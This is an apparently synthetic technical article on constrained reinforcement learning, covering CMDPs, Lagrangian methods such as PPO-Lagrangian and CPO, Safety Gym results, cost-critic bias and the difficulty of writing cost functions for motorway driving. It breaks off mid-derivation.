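# Constrained reinforcement learning without a ground-truth cost function

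## What a cost function is and what it means to know it

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the cost, within a limit. The cost usually represents danger or damage, such as collisions, broken objects, time spent too close to a person, or harmful sentences in a language model's output. Most standard algorithms assume that the agent receives a correct cost value at every step. In a simulator, a programmer has written the code that provides this value, but outside a simulator there is often no source for it. Researchers now try to estimate the cost from people's judgements, examples of careful behaviour, or rules in plain language.

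### The constrained Markov decision process

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent is in a state s_t at each time step t, which describes its situation, and picks an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state, with transition probabilities the agent usually does not know, and returns a reward r(s_t, a_t), a number that measures progress on the task. The agent picks actions according to its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. One run of the policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on. A segment is a contiguous part of a trajectory. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to maximize the expected total reward.

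Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, considered a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, low probabilities of loss and high throughput. His controller minimises one of them subject to inequality constraints on the others. Research on safe learning took over this framework, the constrained Markov decision process or CMDP, and usually writes the main objective as a reward:

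maximise J_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

J_r(π) is the policy's expected total reward and J_c(π) its expected total cost. E is the average over the trajectories the policy generates. The discount factor γ, at most 1, gives later steps less weight, but many experiments set it to 1 and sum over a run of fixed length. The cost function c(s,a) gives each state-action pair a number, normally zero or more, for how much it counts against safety. The limit d is the budget, which many papers call the threshold. The formulation has barely changed, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) still describes an agent that receives both a reward and a cost at each timestep.

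The definition does not specify what c measures. It can be an indicator, equal to 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, or a continuous function of the distance to some boundary, as *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. With an indicator and no discounting, J_c is the expected number of unsafe steps in a run.

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes to the same door, and each step it takes in a corridor where people walk has a cost of 1. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 40, while the slow route earns 6 and has a cost of 10. The robot would always take the fast route if there were no limit on cost. A budget of 25 prevents this, but always taking the slow route would leave 15 units of the budget unused.

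### Why safety has a number of its own

An alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward and train on r − w·c, where w is a fixed weight. The fast route then scores 10 − 40w and the slow route 6 − 10w. Neither score depends on the budget of 25. The fast route is better on every run if w is small, and the slow route is if w is large.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a suite of simulated robot tasks. The paper raises two objections to expressing a safety requirement as a fixed weight. First, a designer cannot tell which weight will satisfy the requirement before running the algorithm. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. Second, even a fixed weight that ends in a safe policy does nothing to keep the agent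 within its limits while it is still learning.

Guessing the penalty coefficient also takes a lot of compute. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, replicated an experiment from outside reinforcement learning in which a neural network could use only half of its parameters. Finding a suitable coefficient by bisection took seven full training runs, for a problem that a constrained method can solve in one. Their point about accountability seems more important for safety. A budget is stated in the units of the cost, so anyone can check whether a policy meets it and see when it has been raised. Lowering a penalty weight also allows more of the cost, but it can pass for routine tuning. They accept that a penalty may be the better tool when a quantity really is a preference to trade against others.

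Part of their case rests on non-convex problems, where there may be no fixed weight that recovers the constrained solution. The difficulty is slightly different for a CMDP with finitely many states, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains. Fixing the weight leaves an ordinary decision problem, which always has an optimal policy that never randomises. But in some CMDPs the best policy must choose at random between actions. So even with the ideal weight, many policies have equal scores, and only some of them solve the original problem. Practical algorithms do put a weight on the cost, the Lagrange multiplier λ, but they keep changing it during training in response to the budget.

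Ray and colleagues also conjecture that cost functions are easier to reuse across tasks than rewards. For example, a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling widgets helps little with a different product. If this holds, a cost function is worth learning carefully because one good estimate could serve many tasks.

### Hard and soft constraints

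The constraint J_c(π) ≤ d limits a policy's average cost. A policy that causes an accident of cost 1,000 in 2% of its runs and no cost in the rest has an expected cost of 20, so it meets a budget of 25. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) calls such a constraint soft: the budget is above the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, so some trajectories may exceed it if others cost little enough to keep the average within it. A hard constraint sets the budget at that minimum, which is commonly zero. Since costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means that the probability of a costly trajectory is zero.

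*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven forms of constraint, including intermediate ones such as a limit on each run's total cost that must hold with probability 1, and a limit on the cost of each single step. For the robot with two routes, the form of the constraint affects which routes are allowed. If the total cost of every run must stay below 25, only the slow route qualifies. If the budget is zero, neither route qualifies and the problem has no solution. If the limit applies to expected cost, the robot may take the fast route some of the time. The expected-cost version is one of the most popular, which Wachi and colleagues attribute to the total cost having the same structure as the total reward, so that the same methods can estimate both.

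### What "known cost" can mean

Papers that assume a known cost do not all assume the same thing. The phrase, and its opposite, cover at least four situations:

- **A readable formula.** Someone has written down c(s,a), and a program can evaluate it for any state and action, including ones that the agent has never tried. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint explicit when it has a closed form of this kind, and implicit when the agent must learn a function that checks it.
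- **An observed value.** The agent receives the number c(s_t, a_t) after each step but has no access to the rule behind it. Safety Gym works like this. Each call to the simulator returns the next observation, the reward and a small record that contains the cost.
- **Partial labels.** An evaluator, human or program, judges some of the agent's behaviour, and the rest goes without any cost signal. This is the setting of Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*.
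- **No labels.** There are only demonstrations by experts who respected the constraint, or a text that describes it.

Most of the well-known algorithms are model-free, meaning they improve the policy from sampled trajectories without building a model of the environment. They use only the observed values of the cost function, not its formula. The algorithm adds up the costs along each trajectory, estimates from these sums which actions lead to more cost, and makes those actions less likely. It never differentiates c or evaluates it at a state the agent has not visited. A readable formula matters more to methods that plan ahead, since they have to compare the costs of actions before taking any of them.

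The standard assumption requires something to give the agent the correct cost at every step of training, which can mean millions of steps. The agent does not need the formula itself. But a human observer cannot supply that many costs, so in practice code computes them, and somebody still has to write the formula.

The word "unknown" also needs to be read carefully. Papers in regret theory, which bounds how much a learner loses while it is still learning, often describe CMDPs with unknown constraints. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020), for instance, assumes that the agent knows the budgets from the start but not the transitions, the reward or the constraint costs. Each constraint cost is a random variable between 0 and 1 with an unknown mean, which the agent estimates from samples collected along the trajectories it visits, allowing for the remaining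 uncertainty. The paper measures safety by adding up the amounts by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the budget over K episodes. For two of its algorithms, this sum grows roughly with the square root of K, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero.

That guarantee is for a cost that the agent observes with noise. Later work varies how much the agent sees. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) distinguishes earlier papers by whether they assume full feedback, where the learner sees the costs of all actions, or bandit feedback, where it sees only the costs of the actions it took. The learner receives a cost signal in both cases, and noise in that signal averages out with more visits to the same state. An evaluator who consistently overlooks a certain danger, or who sees only whole segments and cannot tell which moment was bad, introduces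 errors that repetition alone will not remove, and the square-root bounds do not carry over to such cases.

### Ground truth is a stipulation

Researchers who learn a cost function compare it with what they call the ground truth. The term has two meanings, and a cost that is correct under one can easily be wrong under the other. In experiments, the ground truth is normally the output of a function in the simulator, which the researchers have decided to treat as correct. Where they explain why the work matters, it tends to mean what people would judge to be safe, which nobody has written down.

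Safety Gym shows how much a simulator's cost function depends on its designers' choices. In the Goal1 task, a robot drives to a target among hazards, with a vase also in the scene, but hitting the vase incurs no cost. In Goal2, hitting a vase does incur a cost, although the object and the collision are the same. A cost model (a learned estimate of the cost function, written ĉ) that assigned a cost to hitting the vase in Goal1 would be counted as wrong, even though most vase owners would agree that the collision should have a cost.

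Chirra and colleagues assume that the evaluator's feedback is based on a ground-truth cost. Their analysis needs some such assumption, because bounding the error requires a target to measure it against. They also remark that safety often involves subjective judgement, which can vary from person to person. These two positions are consistent only if the evaluator is a program or one person with stable standards. If several people provide the labels, those labels may not reflect a single cost function.

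A hand-written cost is therefore already an approximation. Ray and colleagues address the criticism that constrained learning only moves the specification problem from the reward to the cost, since an error in either can produce an unsafe agent. They answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. This is reasonable, but a study that perfectly recovers the simulator's cost function shows only that its method can recover a function, not how close that function is to anyone's idea of safety.

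Someone must also supply the budget. Safety Gym provides costs and leaves the budget to the human designer. Chirra and colleagues assume that the budget is known because it often represents a predefined limit on acceptable risk. This is plausible when the cost counts something that people already count, such as collisions, but less so for a learned cost, whose scale may be arbitrary. Underestimating costs makes a policy unsafe, and overestimating them makes it too cautious. If a cost model halves every true cost, the fast route appears to cost 20, which fits a budget of 25, so the robot takes it every time at a true cost of 40. If the model instead triples every cost, even the slow route appears to cost 30, so the robot has no permissible route and stands still.

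### Four substitutes

Researchers have tried four kinds of evidence in place of a given cost function. With labels, an evaluator marks states or segments as safe or unsafe, and a classifier trained on these marks supplies the cost. With comparisons, an evaluator picks the safer of two behaviours, and a model turns many such choices into a score. With demonstrations, experts act within the constraint, and the learner infers the cost from the higher-reward behaviour they avoid. With written rules, a language model or a similar system translates a constraint stated in ordinary language into a cost for each situation.

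## Learning with a given cost: PPO-Lagrangian and its relatives

The usual algorithms treat the Lagrange multiplier λ as a price on cost and search for its right value during training.

### From a budget to a price

The price is never negative, and the Lagrangian joins it with reward, cost and budget in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The constrained problem is the same as max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ). Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ ≥ 0 to minimise L. If the policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push L towards minus infinity by raising λ. If the policy meets the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so λ = 0 is the opponent's best choice, which leaves J_r(π). A policy that maximises L against this opponent therefore earns the most reward among those that meet the budget.

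Algorithms work from the other end. They hold λ fixed and improve the policy, then hold the policy fixed and adjust λ. With λ fixed, the term λd is a constant, and the rest of L is the expected total of r − λc, so any method for unconstrained problems can maximise it. With the policy fixed, the derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_c(π) − d). A small step downhill, cut off at zero, gives the update

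λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d))

where η is a learning rate. The price goes up when the policy overspends and down when it has budget to spare.

For the delivery robot, let p be the probability of taking the fast route. The expected reward is 6 + 4p and the expected cost is 10 + 30p. A budget of 25 allows p up to 1/2, so the best policy mixes the routes half and half and earns 8. The Lagrangian is

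L = 6 + 15λ + p (4 − 30λ)

If λ is below 4/30 (about 0.13), the last bracket is positive and the fast route is better, while above 4/30 the slow route is better. At λ = 4/30, the fast route's score, 10 − 40λ, and the slow route's score, 6 − 10λ, are both about 4.67. This λ is also the reward gained per extra unit of budget. Raising the budget from 25 to 28 lets the robot take the fast route 60% of the time, which raises its average reward from 8 to 8.4, or 4/30 per unit.

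The update rule finds this value of λ, but not quite the policy. If λ starts at 0, η is 0.001, and the robot always switches at once to whichever route scores higher, it first takes the fast route. This exceeds the cost limit by 15, so λ rises by 0.015 per update. After nine updates λ is 0.135 and the robot switches to the slow route. Its cost is now 15 below the limit, so λ falls to 0.12 and the robot switches back, and it continues to alternate. The average cost over many updates approaches 25, but none of the individual policies is the half-and-half mixture, and half of them have a cost of 40.

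### Zero duality gap

Adjusting λ from outside is justified only if the best λ leads to the right answer. Let g(λ) be the largest value of L that any policy can reach at a given λ. A policy that meets the budget has L ≥ J_r, so g(λ) is never less than the best reward achievable within the budget. The lowest point of g is the tightest of these upper bounds, and its distance from the true optimum is the duality gap. For the robot, g is 10 − 15λ up to λ = 4/30 and 6 + 15λ beyond it. Its lowest value is 8, which is also the best reward achievable within the budget, so the gap is zero.

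Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds for CMDPs in general, although the problem is not convex in the policy. The proof requires bounded rewards and costs, as well as Slater's condition, which means that at least one policy stays strictly below the budget. It describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and for any mixture of two policies' frequencies, some policy has exactly those frequencies. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, and a straight line whose slope is the Lagrange multiplier can touch its graph at any point. In the robot's case, the graph between the two routes is a straight line with slope 4/30.

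Slater's condition fails when costs are never negative and the budget is zero, because no policy can have a cost below zero. The theorem therefore does not apply to the strictest constraint, which allows no cost at all. The update rule also works poorly in this case, because J_c − d is never negative and so λ can never decrease.

The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can approximate every policy to within ε in every state, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1−γ). They concede that most policies in use do not meet this condition, because the network typically outputs only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, a robot that draws its steering angle from a bell curve cannot turn left half the time and right half the time at a junction, because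 a curve centered between the two routes makes driving straight ahead the most likely action.

Their convergence result for the algorithm also assumes that, for every λ, the learner gets within some δ of the best policy for that λ. It is usually impossible to check this for a deep network. Even if the assumption holds, the result bounds the value g(λ), not the cost of the final policy. At λ = 4/30, the robot's g is exactly 8, but the robot may be taking the fast route at a cost of 40. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) overstates the theorem by citing it as a guarantee that the Lagrangian approach converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data.

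A small experiment by Paternain and colleagues illustrates the difference. An agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, with at most a 1% probability of crossing the unsafe one. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each λ, the gap practically vanished. When a single policy-gradient step replaced that algorithm, the gap shrank more slowly. Coarser policies, which had to treat groups of neighbouring cells alike, left larger gaps.

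The result also depends on fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie between two values and the policy is judged by the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive unless the two values are equal.

### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

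PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization, is a policy-gradient method: it makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and it limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO-Lagrangian adds the multiplier. One iteration goes as follows, with a cost value entering at each of the first four steps and again in the evaluation at the end:

1. The current policy runs for a batch of steps, and the program stores the state, action, reward and cost of each one. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for their simpler robots, so the simulator had to supply 30,000 cost values per iteration.
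2. Two networks, the critics, learn to predict the future from a given state. The reward critic predicts the total reward still to come and the cost critic the total cost. The training targets for the cost critic come from the costs that followed each state in the stored data.
3. The program estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much more reward or cost it leads to than the policy's average from that state. It combines the two as A_r − λA_c, and PPO raises the probability of actions for which the result is positive. If the robot currently mixes its routes evenly, the fast route has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 15. At λ = 0.1 the combination is 0.5, so the fast route becomes more likely. At λ = 0.2 it is −1, and the fast route becomes less likely.
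4. The program averages the total cost of the episodes in the batch, subtracts the budget and updates λ. This step uses the costs the agent actually incurred, without the critic's predictions.
5. When training is over, researchers run the final policy and compare its average total cost with the budget.

The same cost function supplies all of these numbers, so an error in it would pass through the final evaluation unnoticed.

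### Violations between updates

The multiplier reacts only after a policy has exceeded the budget. In the example above, the robot's first nine policies all had a cost of 40. That may be harmless in a simulator, but Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, had in mind cases such as a factory arm that could injure people nearby while learning to assemble a new product. Their method, CPO, includes the budget as a constraint in each policy update.

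The difficulty is to know what a new policy will cost before running it. CPO estimates this from the current policy's data. It takes the current cost J_c(π_k) and adds the average cost advantage of the actions the new policy would choose, divided by 1 − γ:

J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

Here the states come from the current policy and the actions from the candidate. The estimate is accurate only if both policies visit similar states, so CPO also limits the average difference between their action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to a small number δ. CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among the candidates inside this trust region whose estimated cost fits the budget.

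Since the cost estimate can be wrong, Achiam and colleagues bound the damage. After an exact update the new policy's discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. This bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the term added to the budget is about 1,400 times ε, so an ε of only 0.1 would allow an excess of 140 over a budget of 25. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably stays within the budget, provided the first policy does, but they expected its steps to be too small for practical use. How well CPO keeps to a budget is therefore mostly an empirical matter.

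### An oscillating price

The multiplier also overshoots. A real policy needs many updates to move from the fast route to the slow one, and λ keeps rising as long as the policy's cost is above 25. By the time the policy has changed, λ is far above 4/30. The robot is needlessly cautious during the long time λ takes to come down, and then the cycle starts again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem from control engineering. Apart from the cut-off at zero, the standard λ is proportional to the sum of all past excesses over the budget, which engineers call integral control. Engineers commonly add two terms. A proportional term depends only on the current excess, so it shrinks as soon as the cost starts to fall. A derivative term depends on how fast the cost is changing, so it can raise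 λ while the cost is climbing but still below the budget. Stooke and colleagues reported that adding these terms gave the best results on Safety Gym at the time and made performance less sensitive to training settings.

*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, however, found no significant difference between PID Lagrangian and the ordinary multiplier on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning. Its results on a task in which a car drives to a goal also show that a limit on average cost can allow individual episodes with much higher costs. Under PID Lagrangian, the average cost was 13.72, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of 48 or more, and the worst hundredth had costs of 83 or more. The competing method tracks the remaining budget as part of the state and aims to keep every episode within it. Its average cost was 0.22 and its 99% quantile was zero, but its task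 reward was slightly lower.

### The Safety Gym experiments of 2019

Ray and colleagues compared these methods on 18 environments. Each environment combined one of three robots (a simple point, a car with two driven wheels or a four-legged robot called Doggo), one of three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons or pushing a box) and one of two obstacle densities. The layout changed at random in every episode, so the agents could not memorise a safe path.

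The hand-written cost was 1 for each step in which the agent did something unsafe, such as entering a hazard area, touching a pillar or a moving object, or pressing the wrong button, and 0 otherwise. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the budget was 25, so a policy could be unsafe in up to 2.5% of its steps on average. Training took 10 million steps for the point and the car and 100 million for Doggo. The table gives averages over three runs in each of the 18 environments, relative to unconstrained PPO. TRPO is an older trust-region method on which CPO is based.

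| Method | Reward | Excess over budget | Cost per step during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the budget but gave up between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. CPO kept much more of the reward, mainly because it still exceeded the budget by 59% as much as unconstrained PPO did. This contradicted the 2017 paper, and Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors that matter more in harder environments. They had also left out a learned predictor of failures that the original CPO experiments used, and had tuned all methods by hand, so the table does not establish the best each method could do. The Doggo robot could learn to walk without constraints but could not learn to walk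 safely, and PPO-Lagrangian's normalised reward on it was 0.0.

Ray and colleagues pointed out that methods like PPO-Lagrangian must keep collecting unsafe experience to learn from it, because they discard old data after each update. Better tuning would not remove this limit.

### What has changed since

Recent papers have replaced the original suite with its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Software has also become more standard. Girstl and colleagues, for example, took their baselines from OmniSafe, a shared library of constrained algorithms. The tests have changed less, and Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, still trained for 10 million steps, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25. They added tasks in which simulated robots must run below a speed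 limit. The cost still comes from the simulator, and they state that it has no noise.

Other recent work relaxes the assumption that the cost function stays the same. The critics in PPO-Lagrangian learn the environment's dynamics and its costs together, so they must relearn both when the cost function changes. Girstl and colleagues separate the two. One part of their network predicts which features of the environment the agent will encounter later, and another converts those features into a cost per step. When the dangerous cells in their small navigation world moved, their method needed only a few interactions to adapt, because it could refit the second part alone. Refitting still requires correct cost values from the changed environment.

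### How a critic underestimates correct costs

The cost critic can mispredict future cost even when the cost values it learns from are correct. The simulator returns only the cost of the last step, while the critic has to predict the total over the rest of the episode from limited data. Its predictions contain errors, and training then favors some of those errors over others.

Suppose the robot can choose between two actions, each with a true future cost of 30. The critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, independently of the other. These errors average to zero, but a learner that is over budget picks the action with the lower estimate, which is 20 in three cases out of four and 40 in the fourth, or 25 on average. The choice therefore appears, on average, to meet the budget of 25, although both actions exceed it. The critic then uses such estimates as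 targets for earlier states, so the error spreads backwards. Reward critics have the opposite problem, because a learner seeking high reward picks the action with the higher estimate.

Gao and colleagues derive this bias for methods that choose the action with the lowest estimated cost, and extend it to deterministic policies that follow the critic's gradient. CPO and PID Lagrangian normally use randomised policies, so the derivation does not apply to them exactly, and measurements matter more. Gao and colleagues found that, for both methods, the critic's predictions were consistently lower than the average discounted cost over 1,000 actual episodes across several environments.

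In PPO-Lagrangian, this error enters through the policy gradient. The multiplier depends on the costs of whole episodes, so it eventually rises in response to the overspending, but only after the violations have happened. The bias is therefore mainly a problem for safety during exploration, which is also where Gao and colleagues see the harm.

Their remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of states where the agent recently incurred a cost. When the agent reaches a state similar to its nearest neighbours in this memory, MICE adds an artificial cost to the critic's training target. The added cost increases if the critic has been underestimating the costs along sampled trajectories and decreases if it has been overestimating them. In the reported experiments, MICE had far fewer violations than the baselines at similar or better reward, and none on the speed-limit tasks. The critic's cost predictions also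 moved close to the true values.

Making the critic pessimistic everywhere did not have the same effect. When Gao and colleagues added a fixed number in place of the artificial cost, reward fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. Their proof that MICE's estimates converge to the correct values covers only finite problems with a separate table entry for each state and action, visited infinitely often, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental. They also acknowledge that real costs may be noisy, which would make the memory store the wrong states, and suggest selecting states by expected total cost instead.

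### Constrained training without a critic

The other way to avoid a biased critic is to train without one, as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does. This popular method for fine-tuning language models samples a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds Lagrange multipliers to GRPO. Each cost indicates whether an output breaks one rule (1 if it does, 0 if not), so a budget of 0.01 allows 1% of outputs to break that rule.

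Dividing by the standard deviation causes a problem if the weighted costs are subtracted from the reward before standardising. The standard deviation of this mixture depends on all the multipliers, so raising the multiplier for one violation also changes the influence of the reward and of every other constraint. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise the reward and each cost separately and apply the multipliers afterwards. They point out that this no longer optimises exactly the original Lagrangian, so its justification is stability rather than theory.

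In a grid world with lava and a battery that could run low, each of the two violation rates had a limit of 1%. The obvious approach pushed both rates almost to zero early in training and kept them there, which was more cautious than the limits required. With separate standardisation, the rates rose towards the limit as the agent used its budget.

The results on larger tasks are good but mixed. Girgis and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan driving trajectories, and required that 99% of them avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and keep to the correct direction. Their method scored 0.774 overall on real scenes, against 0.737 for PPO-Lagrangian, but PPO-Lagrangian scored higher on harder synthetic scenes, 0.536 to 0.516. PPO-Lagrangian also had fewer collisions on both sets of scenes. Neither method met the 99% target for the drivable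 area, with rates of 92.8% and 89.1% on real scenes.

They also trained models on school mathematics problems, rewarding short answers and making correctness one of the constraints. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 80.2% of problems correctly, compared with 64.2% when trained with PPO-Lagrangian. At 7 billion parameters, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 88.7% and 89.1%.

Dropping the critic removes its bias, but with group comparison the constraint contributes nothing to an update when all the sampled answers have the same cost. This happens when none of them breaks a rule or all of them do. Rare violations will often be missing from a small group, even when a program can check every output perfectly.

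## What it takes to write a cost function: the case of driving

PPO-Lagrangian and similar algorithms need a program that returns the correct cost. Chirra and colleagues use driving as an example of a cost that is hard to write, because it would have to cover behaviours such as aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes. Trying to write a cost function for motorway driving shows where the difficulties are.

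### Four terms for a motorway

The simplest term is a cost of 1 whenever the car hits another vehicle. A simulator can detect contact exactly, but this term treats a scraped mirror and a fatal crash alike. It also ignores fault. The driving benchmark that Girgis and colleagues used counts only at-fault collisions, so someone had to write a rule for assigning fault. The term also misses cases where the car forces another driver into a barrier without touching anything itself.

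The cost function must specify a minimum following distance. Suppose the programmer requires a gap of two seconds, measured as the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. At 30 metres per second that is 60 metres. When the car is stopped in a traffic jam, the formula divides by zero, so the program needs a special case. Two seconds is also too short on ice. If another driver cuts into the gap, the agent incurs a cost for something it did not do, and it may learn to brake sharply to restore the distance, which endangers the car behind.

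Whether a lane change is aggressive is a matter of judgement. The program could test how quickly the car moves sideways, or how hard the driver behind has to brake, but either test would also penalise a car that swerves around a fallen load. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar criticism of a published reward function that penalised changing lanes. The penalty would discourage a car from moving away from a vehicle behaving unpredictably.

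Risky overtaking is even harder to specify, because the risk depends on what could have happened. An overtake may have ended well only because the lorry ahead stayed in its lane. The program has to predict what nearby drivers might do, and someone must decide how likely a crash has to be before the overtake counts as risky. The cost c(s,a) also depends only on the current state and action. A car in the outer lane may be overtaking or just staying there, and the program can tell which only if the state includes what the car did over the last half minute.

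The designer then has to combine the four terms. If each one adds 1 per step, a collision that lasts one step counts as much as one step of driving too close. The designer can weight the terms or give each its own budget, but either way must judge how bad each event is. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the common unit, since government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. It is less clear how to price a passenger's fear, or a broken law whose penalties include fines, lost time and prison.

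### Four expenses

A cost function takes expertise to write and computation to evaluate. It has to be rewritten when the rules or the setting change, and it causes harm when it is wrong.

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* that each constraint needs its own cost function, and that whoever writes it must understand the task and know every harmful object in the environment in advance. On a motorway, that would include shed tyres, deer and drivers going the wrong way.

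Chirra and colleagues argue that a driving cost function must account for every vehicle and pedestrian in the scene, which can make it impractical to compute in a detailed simulator. They support this with reasoning rather than timings. The amount of computation depends on the term. With 30 vehicles nearby and 10 million training steps, checking distances takes 300 million simple calculations, which is not much for a computer. If the overtaking term also has to simulate each vehicle 50 steps ahead, the total rises to 15 billion simulated vehicle steps.

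In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Wang, Fang and colleagues give the example of the driving rule "keep left unless overtaking". Such rules depend on context, differ in wording between jurisdictions and change over time. Wang and colleagues consider it infeasible to maintain a numeric cost function for every variant, particularly when several agents have to follow the rules together.

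These three papers rely on examples like the ones above, not on recorded working hours. The closest measurement of this work is a count of training runs in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Roy, Girgis and colleagues trained a video-game character to reach a goal while following up to three rules, and searched for suitable penalty weights by trying seven values for each rule. With one rule, all 7 runs obeyed it and many also performed well. With two rules, only 2 of 49 runs did both. With three, none of the 343 runs did, although the search used about a billion steps of simulated play. The game's code could easily detect when the character broke a rule, so these figures cover only the tuning and not the work of deciding what counts as a violation.

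### Objectives that experts have written

Knox and colleagues checked how well experts write driving objectives. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and reconstructed the full reward function for ten. For nine of the ten, they had to ask the researchers for details missing from the paper.

They then applied eight sanity checks. Four reveal definite faults: rewarding a way of driving instead of its outcome, ranking drives differently from how people rank them, accepting too much risk, and containing a loophole the agent can learn to exploit. The other four reveal warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

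A check of the ranking compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The calculation was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those scored the crash higher.

The risk check asks how often a car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. Suppose a successful trip scores 100, staying parked 0 and crashing halfway −900. Driving and parking are equally good when the probability p of success satisfies

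100p − 900(1 − p) = 0

so p is 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. If the route is 10 kilometres long, the car covers 95 kilometres per collision. To demand 100,000 kilometres per collision, the designer would have to score a crash at about −1,000,000.

Even the strictest of the nine functions would allow 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, which the researchers agree should not have to meet real-world standards.

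They judged that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded a way of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. They acknowledge that this classification is subjective, but at least one research team had noticed that its racing car failed to find the best line partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A reward function tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used for the tuning.

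These are rewards, and not all of their faults apply to the separate costs of a CMDP. A budget sets the permitted number of collisions directly, so it does not depend on the ratio between a crash penalty and the reward for progress. The crash comparison is therefore better evidence against fixed penalties than against written costs. But a designer can leave out an outcome, count it twice or use a crude proxy as easily in a cost as in a reward.

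A large crash penalty can teach an agent to stay parked early in training, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the agent improves. A Lagrange multiplier makes a similar adjustment automatically, provided the cost it multiplies is correct.

Checking a finished function is also difficult. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these eight checks, and judged them impractical to apply by hand. For example, one check is whether the function unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, but traffic has too many situations for a person to go through. The review proposed automatically generating critical scenarios as a first step.

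### How a wrong cost changes the policy

Let c be the correct cost and ĉ the function the agent trains on, whether someone wrote it or a model learned it. Both totals add up along the same trajectories, so

J_ĉ(π) − J_c(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t (ĉ(s_t, a_t) − c(s_t, a_t)) ]

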